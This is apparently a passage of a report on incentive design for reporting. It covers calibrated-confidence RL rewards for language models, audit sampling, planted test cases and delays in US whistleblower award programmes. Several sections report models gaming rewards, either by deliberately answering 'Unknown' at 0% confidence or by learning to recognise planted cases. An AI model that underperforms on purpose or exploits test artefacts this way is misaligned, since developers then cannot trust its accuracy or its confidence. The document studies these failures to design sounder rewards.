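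Developers can use the same rules as rewards in RL. Standard training rewards a model only for correct answers, lucky guesses included. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence as well, and trained it on a reward they call RLCR:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence

They proved two properties. For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being correct. Among answers with honest confidence, the reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct. The first follows from the Brier score being proper, since the stated confidence has no effect on the one-point bonus. For the second, subtract the honest Brier penalty from the average bonus:

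p − p × (1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so a better answer always brings a higher reward.

The bonus is essential because the model chooses its own answer. With the Brier penalty alone, it could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0% and receive a perfect score. A bounty hunter could do the same by sending 100 worthless reports, each marked 0%. This problem doesn't arise when the programme supplies the items and the reporter only estimates how likely each one is to be real, because the reporter can't change whether they are real.

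A logarithmic penalty can make deliberate failure attractive even with the bonus. The table shows the average reward for an honest answer under three versions.

| Chance that the answer is correct | Bonus minus Brier penalty | Bonus minus twice the Brier penalty | Bonus minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
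| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success loses about 0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence loses nothing. An honest attempt scores better than that only when its chance of success is above about 65%. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that a large enough bonus removes the threshold for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties.

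The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

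Calibration means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, grouped by confidence. "Other tasks" are sets of questions from outside the training subject.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
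|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much more accurate, with little loss of answer accuracy in the subject it trained on. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. But RLCR's calibration error on other tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

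Ranking flags also requires right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR ranked 69% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer correctly, while the ordinary model's stated confidence ranked 50% correctly, no better than chance. The average probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answer was badly calibrated but ranked 72% correctly, slightly more than RLCR. On maths, a separate model trained to predict errors ranked 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 67% for RLCR. A second model may therefore be worth its extra cost for deciding which flags to check first.

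### When models game the confidence term

Damani and colleagues saw deliberate failure in a simple guessing game. The model was given up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. Under the logarithmic version of the reward, it gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Under RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, accuracy did not collapse under the logarithmic version. It was 59.5%, only a little lower than under RLCR.

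Later experiments did find the problem on ordinary question sets. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models under a range of rewards. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on a similarly altered version of HotpotQA and on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems.

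| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Bonus minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Bonus minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Bonus minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bonus minus 0.19 times the logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 42.6% |

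The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because under that reward a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right. The problem is hard to notice because, as Tan and colleagues warn, overall accuracy could rise during training while the model gives up on the difficult questions. In a search for rare flaws, the difficult cases could matter most.

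Models don't always act on the incentive. On BigMath, an easier set of maths problems, doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on the hard problems, where the model succeeded only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues don't establish when models learn to exploit the incentive. A developer can't rely on a model failing to do so, because a successful run on one set of problems is weak evidence about the next.

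The last row of the table shows that a logarithmic penalty can be safe if it is small enough. At a weight of 0.19, the model gains reward by failing deliberately only if it can state confidences below about 0.5%, and the developer can rule those out.

Tan and colleagues also use mixtures over thresholds, like the one described earlier, to build rewards that provably never favour a deliberately wrong answer. This family of rewards includes RLCR and several other proposals. By changing the weights on the thresholds, they could make models more cautious or more confident. One of their rewards puts ten times as much weight on a threshold of 90% as on thresholds near zero, so it punishes false certainty heavily. In most tests, training with this reward gave accuracy close to that of ordinary training, but on easy DeepMath problems it gave only 33%, compared with 53%. A proof about incentives covers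 the best possible behaviour under a reward, which training may not reach.

### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

The most recent comparison is less favourable to RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on the same kind of maths problems and tested them on six sets, including recent competition papers. RLCR again improved calibration, but the models were less accurate than when they were rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was 54.8% instead of 56.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Damani and colleagues used, and 52.1% instead of 59.5% on a version of Llama-8B. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the difference was only 0.6 percentage points.

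Lee and Lee were promoting their own method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than RLCR. But Tan and colleagues had no such motive to understate RLCR's performance, and they also measured a loss of about two points on DeepMath. Developers should expect RLCR to reduce accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to several points, depending on the model and the task, and should compare it with ordinary training before adopting it.

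RL-ARC adds a second confidence score, for the model's reasoning. When the answer is correct, the reward falls if the two scores differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls further if the model reported high confidence in its reasoning. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% on Llama-8B, and was better calibrated than RLCR on both.

With the added penalties, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both added penalties have the same weight as the Brier penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being correct does best by stating 40%. This caution may help in practice, since these models tend to be overconfident, but a programme that multiplies the stated probability by the value of a find would have to correct for it.

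If a developer has items with known answers and the model only has to state how likely each one is to be real, the developer can use the scoring rule directly as the training loss, without RL. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a model that sorts legal documents. This method has the same best answer as RL with a proper reward, but avoids the random variation that comes from sampling the model's answers and scoring them.

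## Deciding which reports to check, and finding what was missed

The reporter in the running example raises 5,850 flags, of which 900 are right. Suppose the programme's checkers have time to check only 1,170 flags, or one in five. The programme must decide which flags to check and what to pay for the others. It also knows nothing about items that nobody flagged.

### Random checks with scaled payments

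The simplest method is to draw the flags at random. The chance that a given flag gets a check is the audit rate, written a. If the programme kept its usual $1,000 bounty and paid only for confirmed flags, an audit rate of 20% would cut the average payment for a certain find to $200. To make up for this, the programme can divide both payments by the audit rate. It pays B/a when a check confirms the flag and charges F/a when a check refutes it. The average payment is then the same as if it checked everything:

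a × (p × B/a − (1 − p) × F/a) = p × B − (1 − p) × F

At a 20% audit rate, the $1,000 bounty becomes $5,000 and the $52 charge becomes $260. The reporting threshold stays at 5%. The total cost of bounties also stays the same, because the programme pays $5,000 for 180 finds instead of $1,000 for 900. At $500 a check, the cost of checking falls from $2.9 million to $585,000.

But 720 correct flags go unchecked. At $10,000 each, they are worth $7.2 million, about three times what the programme saves. A software company gains nothing from a correct report that nobody reads. Random checks therefore make sense when checkers are scarce, or when the programme acts on flags without waiting for a check, as a bank does when it blocks a suspicious payment.

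Scaled payments are also much less predictable. A reporter with one certain find has a one-in-five chance of $5,000 instead of a sure $1,000. Even someone with ten certain finds has an 11% chance of earning nothing. Many people would want a higher average payment before accepting that risk.

The larger charge works only if reporters can pay it. If the programme pays the $5,000 bounty but can collect only $52 for a false alarm, the reporting threshold drops from 5% to about 1%. Reporters also have to trust the random draw that decides which flags to check, since the programme saves $5,000 whenever it skips a correct flag. The programme could use a public random number, published after the reports are in, so that anyone can verify which flags were due for a check.

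### Checking the most promising flags first

When checkers choose flags at random, they spend much of their time on flags that are unlikely to be correct. In the earlier example of 100 flags, checking the 20 rated at 60% found 12 real cases on average, while checking 20 at random found four. But if checkers choose flags by their stated probability, reporters can influence which flags get checked by changing the probabilities they state.

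A proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, does not prevent this if it applies only to the flags that someone checks. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. It pays the last forecaster for improving on the current forecast, but it can score only the forecast for the investment it makes. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of a profit and wind two-fifths. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

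If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind, where the forecaster has added nothing and so earns nothing. If the forecaster instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the forecaster earns 2/9 of a point on average for correcting the solar forecast. A reporter could likewise understate the case for one flag so that the checkers examine another.

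Chen and colleagues prove that a market of this kind rewards honesty only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen. The company also has to divide the score by that chance, just as a programme divides the bounty by the audit rate. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant seldom grades, unless those questions count for more when graded.

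In the example of 100 flags, the programme could divide its 20 checks like this:

| Stated probability | Flags | Chance of a check | Checks on average | Real cases found on average | Bounty | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 80% | 16 | 9.6 | $1,250 | $65 |
| 10% | 80 | 5% | 4 | 0.4 | $20,000 | $1,040 |

The checkers find ten real cases, two fewer than if they looked only at the top group. A reporter now earns the same on average whichever probability they state. To give them a reason to state the true probability, the programme would have to scale a proper scoring rule in the same way. A cautious reporter might still prefer the 60% label, because it brings a steadier income.

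*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring people on something observable that doesn't depend on the decision. For software flaws, this might be the result of an automatic test that runs on every flag. The programme could then check the best flags without selecting any at random, but only if the test is a good guide to whether the flaw is real.

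Ranking flags by the reporter's past accuracy has the same drawbacks as requiring a minimum accuracy record. Veterans with good records can submit some guesses and still rank high, while newcomers may never get the checks they need to build a record. Reserving a few checks for randomly chosen low-ranked flags gives newcomers a chance to build one.

Another approach is to check bigger claims more often. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study students who mark their own home exams and can cheat, while the teacher can retest only a few. They first assume that a retest always reveals the true score. The best scheme sets a cutoff score and gives it, without a retest, to anyone who claims less. Above the cutoff, the chance of a retest rises with the claim, just fast enough that a liar can expect no more than the cutoff score. For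 a typical distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, retesting 20% of students kept the average overstatement below 5% of the grade when the worst punishment was a grade of zero.

Meir and colleagues also cover unreliable retests, and one of their schemes can be adapted to flags. A reporter states a probability q, and the programme checks the flag with that same probability. A confirmed flag earns 1 point, a refuted one loses 1 and an unchecked one earns q. If the reporter believes the probability is p, the average payment is:

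q × (p − (1 − p)) + (1 − q) × q = p² − (q − p)²

The reporter's average payoff is highest when the reported probability q equals their actual belief p. Someone who believes 30% gains 0.09 points on average by saying 30%, gains nothing by saying 60%, and loses 0.27 by saying 90%. But the programme has to pay for unchecked flags on the reporter's word, and the scheme needs reporters who can lose a point. If nobody can lose anything, Meir and colleagues conjecture that the best option is a mixture of checking everyone and paying everyone in full.

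### What economists have proved about costly checks

Economists have studied costly checks for decades, mostly in settings where the person reporting knows the truth and may lie. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that raises money from an investor and alone knows its earnings, which the investor can pay to verify. If checks can't be random, the best contract under Townsend's assumptions resembles an ordinary loan. The firm owes a fixed amount, and the investor checks only when the firm reports earnings too low to pay it. A firm that pays in full doesn't need to be checked, because it gains nothing by overstating its earnings.

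Townsend then showed by example that random checks can do better. Checking every report of low earnings is more than enough to deter false ones, so the investor can check a little less often without making lies profitable. If the penalty can be harsh enough, the chance of a check can fall almost to zero.

This is a good argument for concentrating checks on the claims that bring money, which in a bounty programme are the flags. But Townsend assumes that the firm knows its own earnings and that checks are always correct. Reporters are often unsure, so rare checks with ruinous penalties would punish honest mistakes, as Becker's enormous fines would. Townsend's model also leaves out the possibility that a reporter is silent because they never looked.

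Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied how an organisation should award a single prize, such as a research grant, when it can verify claims at a cost but can't pay or charge anyone. Each candidate knows how much the organisation would gain by choosing them. They proved that the best procedure is to pick a favoured candidate in advance, who gets the prize unchecked unless another candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a set threshold. In that case, the organisation checks whichever candidate has the highest claimed value minus checking cost, and awards them the prize if the claim is true.

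A software team with time for one repair could choose between proposals this way. If each proposal is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10,000, and a check costs $500, the formula sets the threshold at about $2,660. Fines reduce the need for checks. In a version of the model where every candidate values the prize equally, a fine worth as much as the prize halves how often the organisation has to check.

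Most bounty programmes don't fit these assumptions. They can pay and charge, they can reward many finds at once, and their reporters are unsure whether they are right. Under these assumptions, a candidate is more likely to become the favoured one if their claims are hard to verify, so candidates have a reason to make verification harder. Reporters also have this reason if a bounty programme accepts complicated reports because nobody has time to check them.

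*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) examines how to award a prize when the organisation checks claims after the award and can punish false ones only mildly. With few candidates, the best method gives the prize to the highest claim but sets upper and lower limits on claims. A programme could apply this by treating all stated probabilities above 90% the same, to reduce the gain from exaggerating.

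### Why unflagged items look safe

Suppose a more cautious reporter flags about 500 of the 100,000 items, and 400 of those flags are correct. The other 600 real cases are among the 99,500 unflagged items. If the checkers look only at flags, they only know about the real cases the reporter caught, so recall appears to be 100% when it is really 40%. It would also appear to be 100% for a reporter who flagged only one obvious case.

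Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually follow a positive screening test with a more definitive one, such as a biopsy, but rarely do so after a negative one. Suppose they biopsy all 500 people with positive results and 1% of the 99,500 with negative results, and find 400 cancers in the first group and six in the second. Among the people biopsied, the screening test caught 400 of 406 cancers, or 99%. But six cancers in a 1% sample suggest about 600 among everyone who tested negative, so a better estimate is 400 of 1,000, or 40%. This correction assumes the doctors chose at random which people with negative results to biopsy. If they chose people with worrying symptoms, multiplying by 100 would overestimate the number of missed cancers.

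The same gap makes it hard for a reporter to improve. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that finds out the truth about an item only when it accepts it, much as a person has to taste an apple to know whether it is good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter. The user sees any unwanted email the filter lets through and can correct the mistake, but often never notices when the filter hides a genuine one.

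Raman and colleagues restate a bound from a later paper by Helmbold's team. Take a learner that always finds out the truth, and suppose that it makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses over T items. A learner that finds out only after a flag can keep its average number of mistakes to at most:

M₊ + 2 × √(T × M₋)

If M₊ and M₋ are both 10 and there are 100,000 items, the limit rises from 20 mistakes to 2,010.

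For many problems, Raman and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes must grow with the square root of T. For example, exactly one of many kinds of item may be real, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can stay silent until its first miss shows which kind is real. If it gets feedback only on the items it flags, it could miss that kind every time it appears.

The learner therefore has to flag some items it believes are harmless. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes an algorithm by Helmbold's team that checks a random selection of the items it would otherwise skip. The paper applies this separately to each kind of decision, and checks more often when some kinds are much more common than others. A programme that looks for several types of flaw could do the same, so that the common types don't take up all the checks.

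*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a method that works without random choices for every learnable problem in which the truth follows one of the rules the learner is considering. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose which item to examine next, as a company does when it decides whom to interview. This greatly reduces the mistakes in some problems, but the results imply that in the example with one real kind, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of items.

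### Estimating the misses from a random sample

To estimate how many cases everyone has missed, a programme can check a random sample of unflagged items. In the example with 600 misses among 99,500 unflagged items, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about six. The programme then scales up:

6 / 1,000 × 99,500 ≈ 600 misses

The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is about 240. A 95% range for the number of misses is about 220 to 1,300, which puts recall between 24% and 65%. This is imprecise, but it rules out the 100% we would get by counting only the flagged items. If the sample had contained no misses, there could still be about 300 among the unflagged items.

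At $500 a check, the sample costs $500,000 and finds six real cases worth $60,000, so the programme is mostly paying for information. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks.

A better-chosen sample gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. Suppose the reporter also gives a rough score to unflagged items, and the 10,000 most suspicious ones contain 500 of the 600 misses. The programme could check 500 of these and 500 of the remaining 89,500, and scale up the results from each group separately. The standard error falls to about 165, and the checkers find about 26 real cases instead of six. The programme still has to check some of the less suspicious group, because it can't assume that the scores are right.

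An employer could also use the sample to discourage careless work by charging inspectors for misses in the items they are responsible for. If about 1% of items are audited, the employer would have to charge about $1,000 for each miss found to make the expected charge $10 per miss. This wouldn't suit an open bounty programme, where nobody has agreed to examine everything.

### Planted cases

Planted cases, which are known real cases that the programme inserts itself, are a cheaper way to measure recall. If the programme hides 200 of them among the items and the reporter flags 80, the estimated recall is 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Dividing the 400 confirmed detections by 40% gives an estimate of 1,000 real cases. No expert has to check the planted cases, because they are known to be real. The programme should still pay the normal bounty for each one the reporter flags,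 since finding it took the same work, but this comes to $80,000 instead of the $500,000 for a random sample.

Airports use this method in baggage screening. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then shows the screener a message that the threat was a test. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback.

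People can miss targets because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They weren't professional screeners, but the result suggests that planted cases may improve detection as well as measure it, and that a week with many planted cases will overstate how well people do in a week with few.

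Projected images test only how well someone reads an X-ray. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had carried mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole search, including pat-downs, so they could reveal failures that projected images can't.

The main weakness of planted cases is that reporters may learn what they look like. An inserted picture may have unnaturally sharp edges, and a planted software flaw may differ in style from the code around it. If the reporter finds 70% of the planted cases but only 40% of the real ones, the programme will estimate 171 misses instead of 600. Learning to spot planted cases is a particular risk with an AI model that trains on thousands of them, because it can easily earn the reward by using any telltale sign.

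The programme can test whether planted cases are recognisable by mixing them with confirmed real ones and asking someone to tell them apart. If that person does better than chance, reporters may be able to as well. Putting old, real flaws back into a copy of the software makes the planted cases more realistic, although an AI model may have memorised the published ones. DARPA used synthetic flaws in its AI contest, but a company should never plant flaws in software that its customers run.

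### Paying reporters for agreeing with one another

When no checker is available, a programme can compare reporters with one another. The simplest version pays two people whenever they give the same answer about an item, which works badly when real cases are rare. Suppose two reporters each flag 500 items, are right about 400 of them and make independent mistakes. They catch about 160 of the same real cases and agree on 99.3% of all items. Two people who flag nothing, without looking at any items, earn more because they agree on 100%.

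A better rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged 500 items at random would overlap on two or three. The careful pair overlap on 160, so they earn a clear reward, while people who flag at random or not at all earn nothing on average. Bayesian Truth Serum, a more elaborate method, also asks people to predict others' answers, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

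Meir and colleagues associate such methods with people who don't care how the programme uses their answers but may not want to put in the effort. The methods are less suitable for people who profit when the programme accepts a claim, because those people can coordinate. Even without planning to, two reporters could both flag all code that contains a certain risky command. Two copies of the same AI model could make the same mistakes, and the rule would pay them for agreeing.

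Agreement also can't confirm a case that only one reporter found. In the example, 240 of each reporter's 400 correct flags are on cases the other missed. Paying for agreement rewards none of these, although they may be the most valuable.

Comparing reporters is more useful for deciding where to send the checkers, since a disagreement shows that at least one of the two is wrong. It can also help to estimate the misses once the checkers have confirmed the flags. If each reporter has 400 confirmed detections and 160 of them are the same, the estimated number of real cases is:

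400 × 400 / 160 = 1,000

Ecologists use this method to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. It assumes that the two reporters find cases independently. If both mostly find the easy cases and overlap on 300, the estimate falls to 533, which leaves out nearly half of the real cases.

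## Paying when confirmation takes months or years

The calculations so far assume that reporters are paid soon after they send a flag. But a tax agency may need ten years to collect the money a whistleblower reported, and the whistleblower usually gets nothing until then.

A payment that arrives later is worth less to the person waiting for it. Economists express this with a discount rate, written d. The value today of a bounty B due in n years is:

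B / (1 + d)ⁿ

A $1,000 bounty due in ten years is worth $386 today at a discount rate of 10% a year. The table shows how this discounting affects the reporting threshold in two cases. In the first, preparing a report costs $300 and there is no charge for false alarms. In the second, preparing a report costs $1 and the reporter pays $52 soon after a false alarm.

| Wait for the bounty | Value today of $1,000 | Threshold with $300 of work | Threshold with a $52 charge |
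|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 year | $909 | 33% | 5.5% |
| 3 years | $751 | 40% | 6.6% |
| 5 years | $621 | 48% | 7.9% |
| 10 years | $386 | 78% | 12% |

If the programme collected the charge when it paid the bounty, the wait would reduce the present value of both, and the second threshold would stay near 5%. If it instead held the $52 as a deposit for ten years and returned it without interest, the threshold would be 13%.

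Delay also discourages searching. In the earlier example, a search that took $3,000 of a researcher's time brought in $4,000 on average with a $10,000 bounty. If the bounty takes ten years to arrive, that $4,000 is worth only about $1,540 today. To make up for the wait, the programme would have to promise a bounty of about $26,000. If it can borrow at 4%, that promise costs as much as paying $17,500 today. Paying early is therefore cheaper when the programme discounts future money less than the reporter does, provided the programme can be sure the flag is right.

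### Three American whistleblower programmes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays people whose original information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must pay a whistleblower an award if their information leads it to collect money in a case with more than $2 million in dispute. If the taxpayer is an individual, the taxpayer's income must also exceed $200,000. In smaller cases, the IRS can choose to pay. The IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) has the latest detailed figures, and the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office* gives the average waits.

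The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has defrauded it. The Justice Department can take over the suit or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* cover the year to September 2025.

| | SEC | IRS | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | Sanctions above $1 million, then collection | Collection, and the end of the taxpayer's rights to appeal or claim a refund | A settlement or judgment, then collection |
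| Usual award | 10–30% of money collected | 15–30% of money collected in mandatory cases | 15–30% of the recovery |
| Reports in the latest year | About 27,000 tips | 5,660 submissions | 1,297 suits |
| Awards in that year | Over $60 million to 48 people | $123.5 million in 105 awards | $330 million |
| Typical wait | No average in the annual report | 10.9 years for mandatory awards, 9.8 for discretionary ones | About three years to resolve a suit |

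These figures don't give a success rate, because most awards relate to reports from earlier years. The SEC's awards also vary widely. *Grassley, Warren Seek to Strengthen SEC Whistleblower Program*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that they totaled $255 million in fiscal 2024 and that the SEC used to have a years-long backlog of award claims.

The IRS office that handles awards accounted for about 1.1 of the 10.9 years that mandatory awards took. Audits, appeals, court cases, collection and waiting for the refund period to end took up the rest. The office paid these awards an average of 48 days after all the legal requirements were met. Hiring more people to process awards would therefore shorten the wait only slightly.

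Kramer Levin's *What New Data on FCA Enforcement Tells Us* put the median time from filing a False Claims Act suit to its final resolution at 3.3 years in early 2021, up from 2.8 in 2017. The median includes suits that failed, so successful whistleblowers may wait longer.

The suits begin in secret, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. The law allows 60 days, but the department can ask for extensions. In one case the department took eight years. By then much of the alleged fraud was too old to pursue, and an appeals court removed more than half of the damages awarded at trial, according to JD Supra's *5th Circuit Trims FCA Award*. Since a whistleblower's share depends on what the government recovers, a slow investigation can reduce the payment for a correct report as well as delay it.

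### Why these programmes wait for the money

Collected money is strong evidence that a report was useful. An accusation that fails in court brings in nothing, so nobody gets paid for it. Paying a percentage also means that a whistleblower who exposes a larger fraud receives more, and no official has to estimate the report's value in advance. The programme also avoids paying awards from money that it later has to return. The IRS waits until the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund, because otherwise it might have to recover an award that the whistleblower has already spent.

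Under the False Claims Act, whistleblowers' payments can lag far behind a court victory. In 2025, settlements and judgments in whistleblower suits doubled to $5.3 billion, while whistleblowers' shares fell by 31%. Those shares were 6% of the year's total, compared with 16% over the whole period since 1986. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the record total includes large judgments under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company. The government hasn't collected any money from those judgments, so it has nothing to share yet.

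### True reports that earn nothing

Tying payment to collection excludes many reports that are probably right. In fiscal 2024, the IRS turned down 1,451 claims that raised valid issues because the likely tax was too small to justify the staff time, and another 613 because the legal time limit had passed or was too close. Together these are almost three times the 700 claims it paid, although the IRS had only reviewed the rejected claims, not confirmed them through an audit. In 44 more cases, it finished its work and agreed that tax was due but never collected any.

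Because of the SEC's $1 million minimum, a tip that leads to a $1.1 million settlement can earn the whistleblower between $110,000 and $330,000, while an equally accurate tip that leads to a $900,000 settlement earns nothing. Even above the minimum, the SEC doesn't pay until it collects from the offender. In 2025 it granted an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a lot of time, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected.

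Other cases go unpaid because the government doesn't pursue them. HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part I* (2021) found that the Justice Department declines about three-quarters of False Claims Act suits, and that defendants almost always win the suits it declines. Some of those suits are surely weak, but the number an agency pursues also depends on its staff. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection workforce in fiscal 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. A whistleblower's chance of payment can therefore fall even if the report is just as good.

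These risks add to the effect of delay. Suppose an employee could receive a $2 million award but would lose $200,000 in earnings by reporting. With immediate payment, reporting is worthwhile if the chance of an award is above 10%. With an 11-year wait and a 10% discount rate, the award is worth about $700,000 and the threshold rises to 29%. If only half of all correct reports lead to payment, the employee would have to be more than 57% sure of being right.

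It's harder to show that the wait keeps people from reporting. In Mondaq's *IRS Whistleblower Program Reform*, a law firm gives its view that the delays have discouraged participation, but offers no supporting data. Meanwhile, False Claims Act suits reached a record in 2025, and the IRS (2026) reports unprecedented numbers of submissions since it introduced an online form. The form makes reporting easier, which could hide the effect of delay. The total also doesn't show whether people with the most to lose, such as senior employees with inside knowledge, are reporting.

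### Ways to pay sooner

The IRS already makes some payments in stages. When one report leads to several tax cases, it can pay for the finished cases while the others continue. These partial payments made up 89% of the award money in fiscal 2024, up from 70% a year earlier. The average wait is still about ten years because the IRS has to finish each case, including collecting the money, before paying for it.

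A programme could shorten the wait further by paying at an earlier milestone. If it paid $300 of a $1,000 bounty on a first review and the rest ten years later, the whole bounty would be worth $570 today instead of $386. But people could then profit by getting fabricated flags past the first review. If that review accepts 20% of fabricated flags and the programme charges $52 for each one rejected, a fabricated flag earns about $17 on average from the first payment alone. The programme would need a stricter review or a smaller first payment.

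Bug-bounty programmes can pay at triage, when a reviewer first accepts a report, or once the flaw is fixed. There is little public evidence on which works better. At a 10% discount rate, a three-month wait for a fix reduces the value of a $1,000 bounty by only about $24. But the risk that the fix never comes matters more, since if the company leaves a fifth of real flaws unrepaired, paying at the fix costs an accurate reporter $200 per report on average. Paying at triage avoids this loss and stops a company from delaying payment by delaying the repair.

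To limit losses from mistakes at triage, the programme could reserve the right to take the money back. Like deductions from later bounties, this works only if reporters keep the same account. If triage accepts 20% of fabricated flags and the programme can't recover the full bounty, each fabricated flag earns about $157 on average. The threat of repayment could also worry honest reporters, especially if they would have to return money years after spending it.

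A guaranteed decision date would at least limit the uncertainty. *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a bill that would give the SEC about a year to make a first decision on an award claim. PolicyRisk explains that the year would run from the filing deadline or the end of related court cases, with extensions possible for complex claims. The time spent investigating and prosecuting wouldn't count. But a deadline can push officials to reject difficult claims, since a refusal is quicker to write than a careful assessment. If claims were instead approved automatically when the deadline passed, people would have a reason to send complicated reports when the office was busiest.

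A gentler remedy is to pay interest on IRS awards, which currently earn none. Under a bill described in the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 7959* (2026), interest would start 12 months after the IRS had collected all the money and the taxpayer had lost the right to a refund. It would stop when the IRS sent its preliminary decision. The National Whistleblower Center's *The House of Representatives Passes the IRS Whistleblower Program Improvement Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 346 votes to 10 in April 2026. But for the mandatory awards paid in 2024, the IRS on average sent its preliminary decision before interest would have started. Whistleblowers would earn interest in some late cases, but not for most of the ten-year wait.

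Another idea is to let reporters sell their claims. An investor who discounts at 5% values a certain $1,000 in ten years at $614, so both sides would gain from a sale at $500. But the buyer can't easily tell a strong claim from a weak one, and the people most eager to sell may be those who doubt their own reports. A seller also loses the financial reason to keep helping. That matters at the SEC, where whistleblowers explain complicated transactions and sometimes meet investigators many times. A buyer could reduce both problems by buying only half of the claim.

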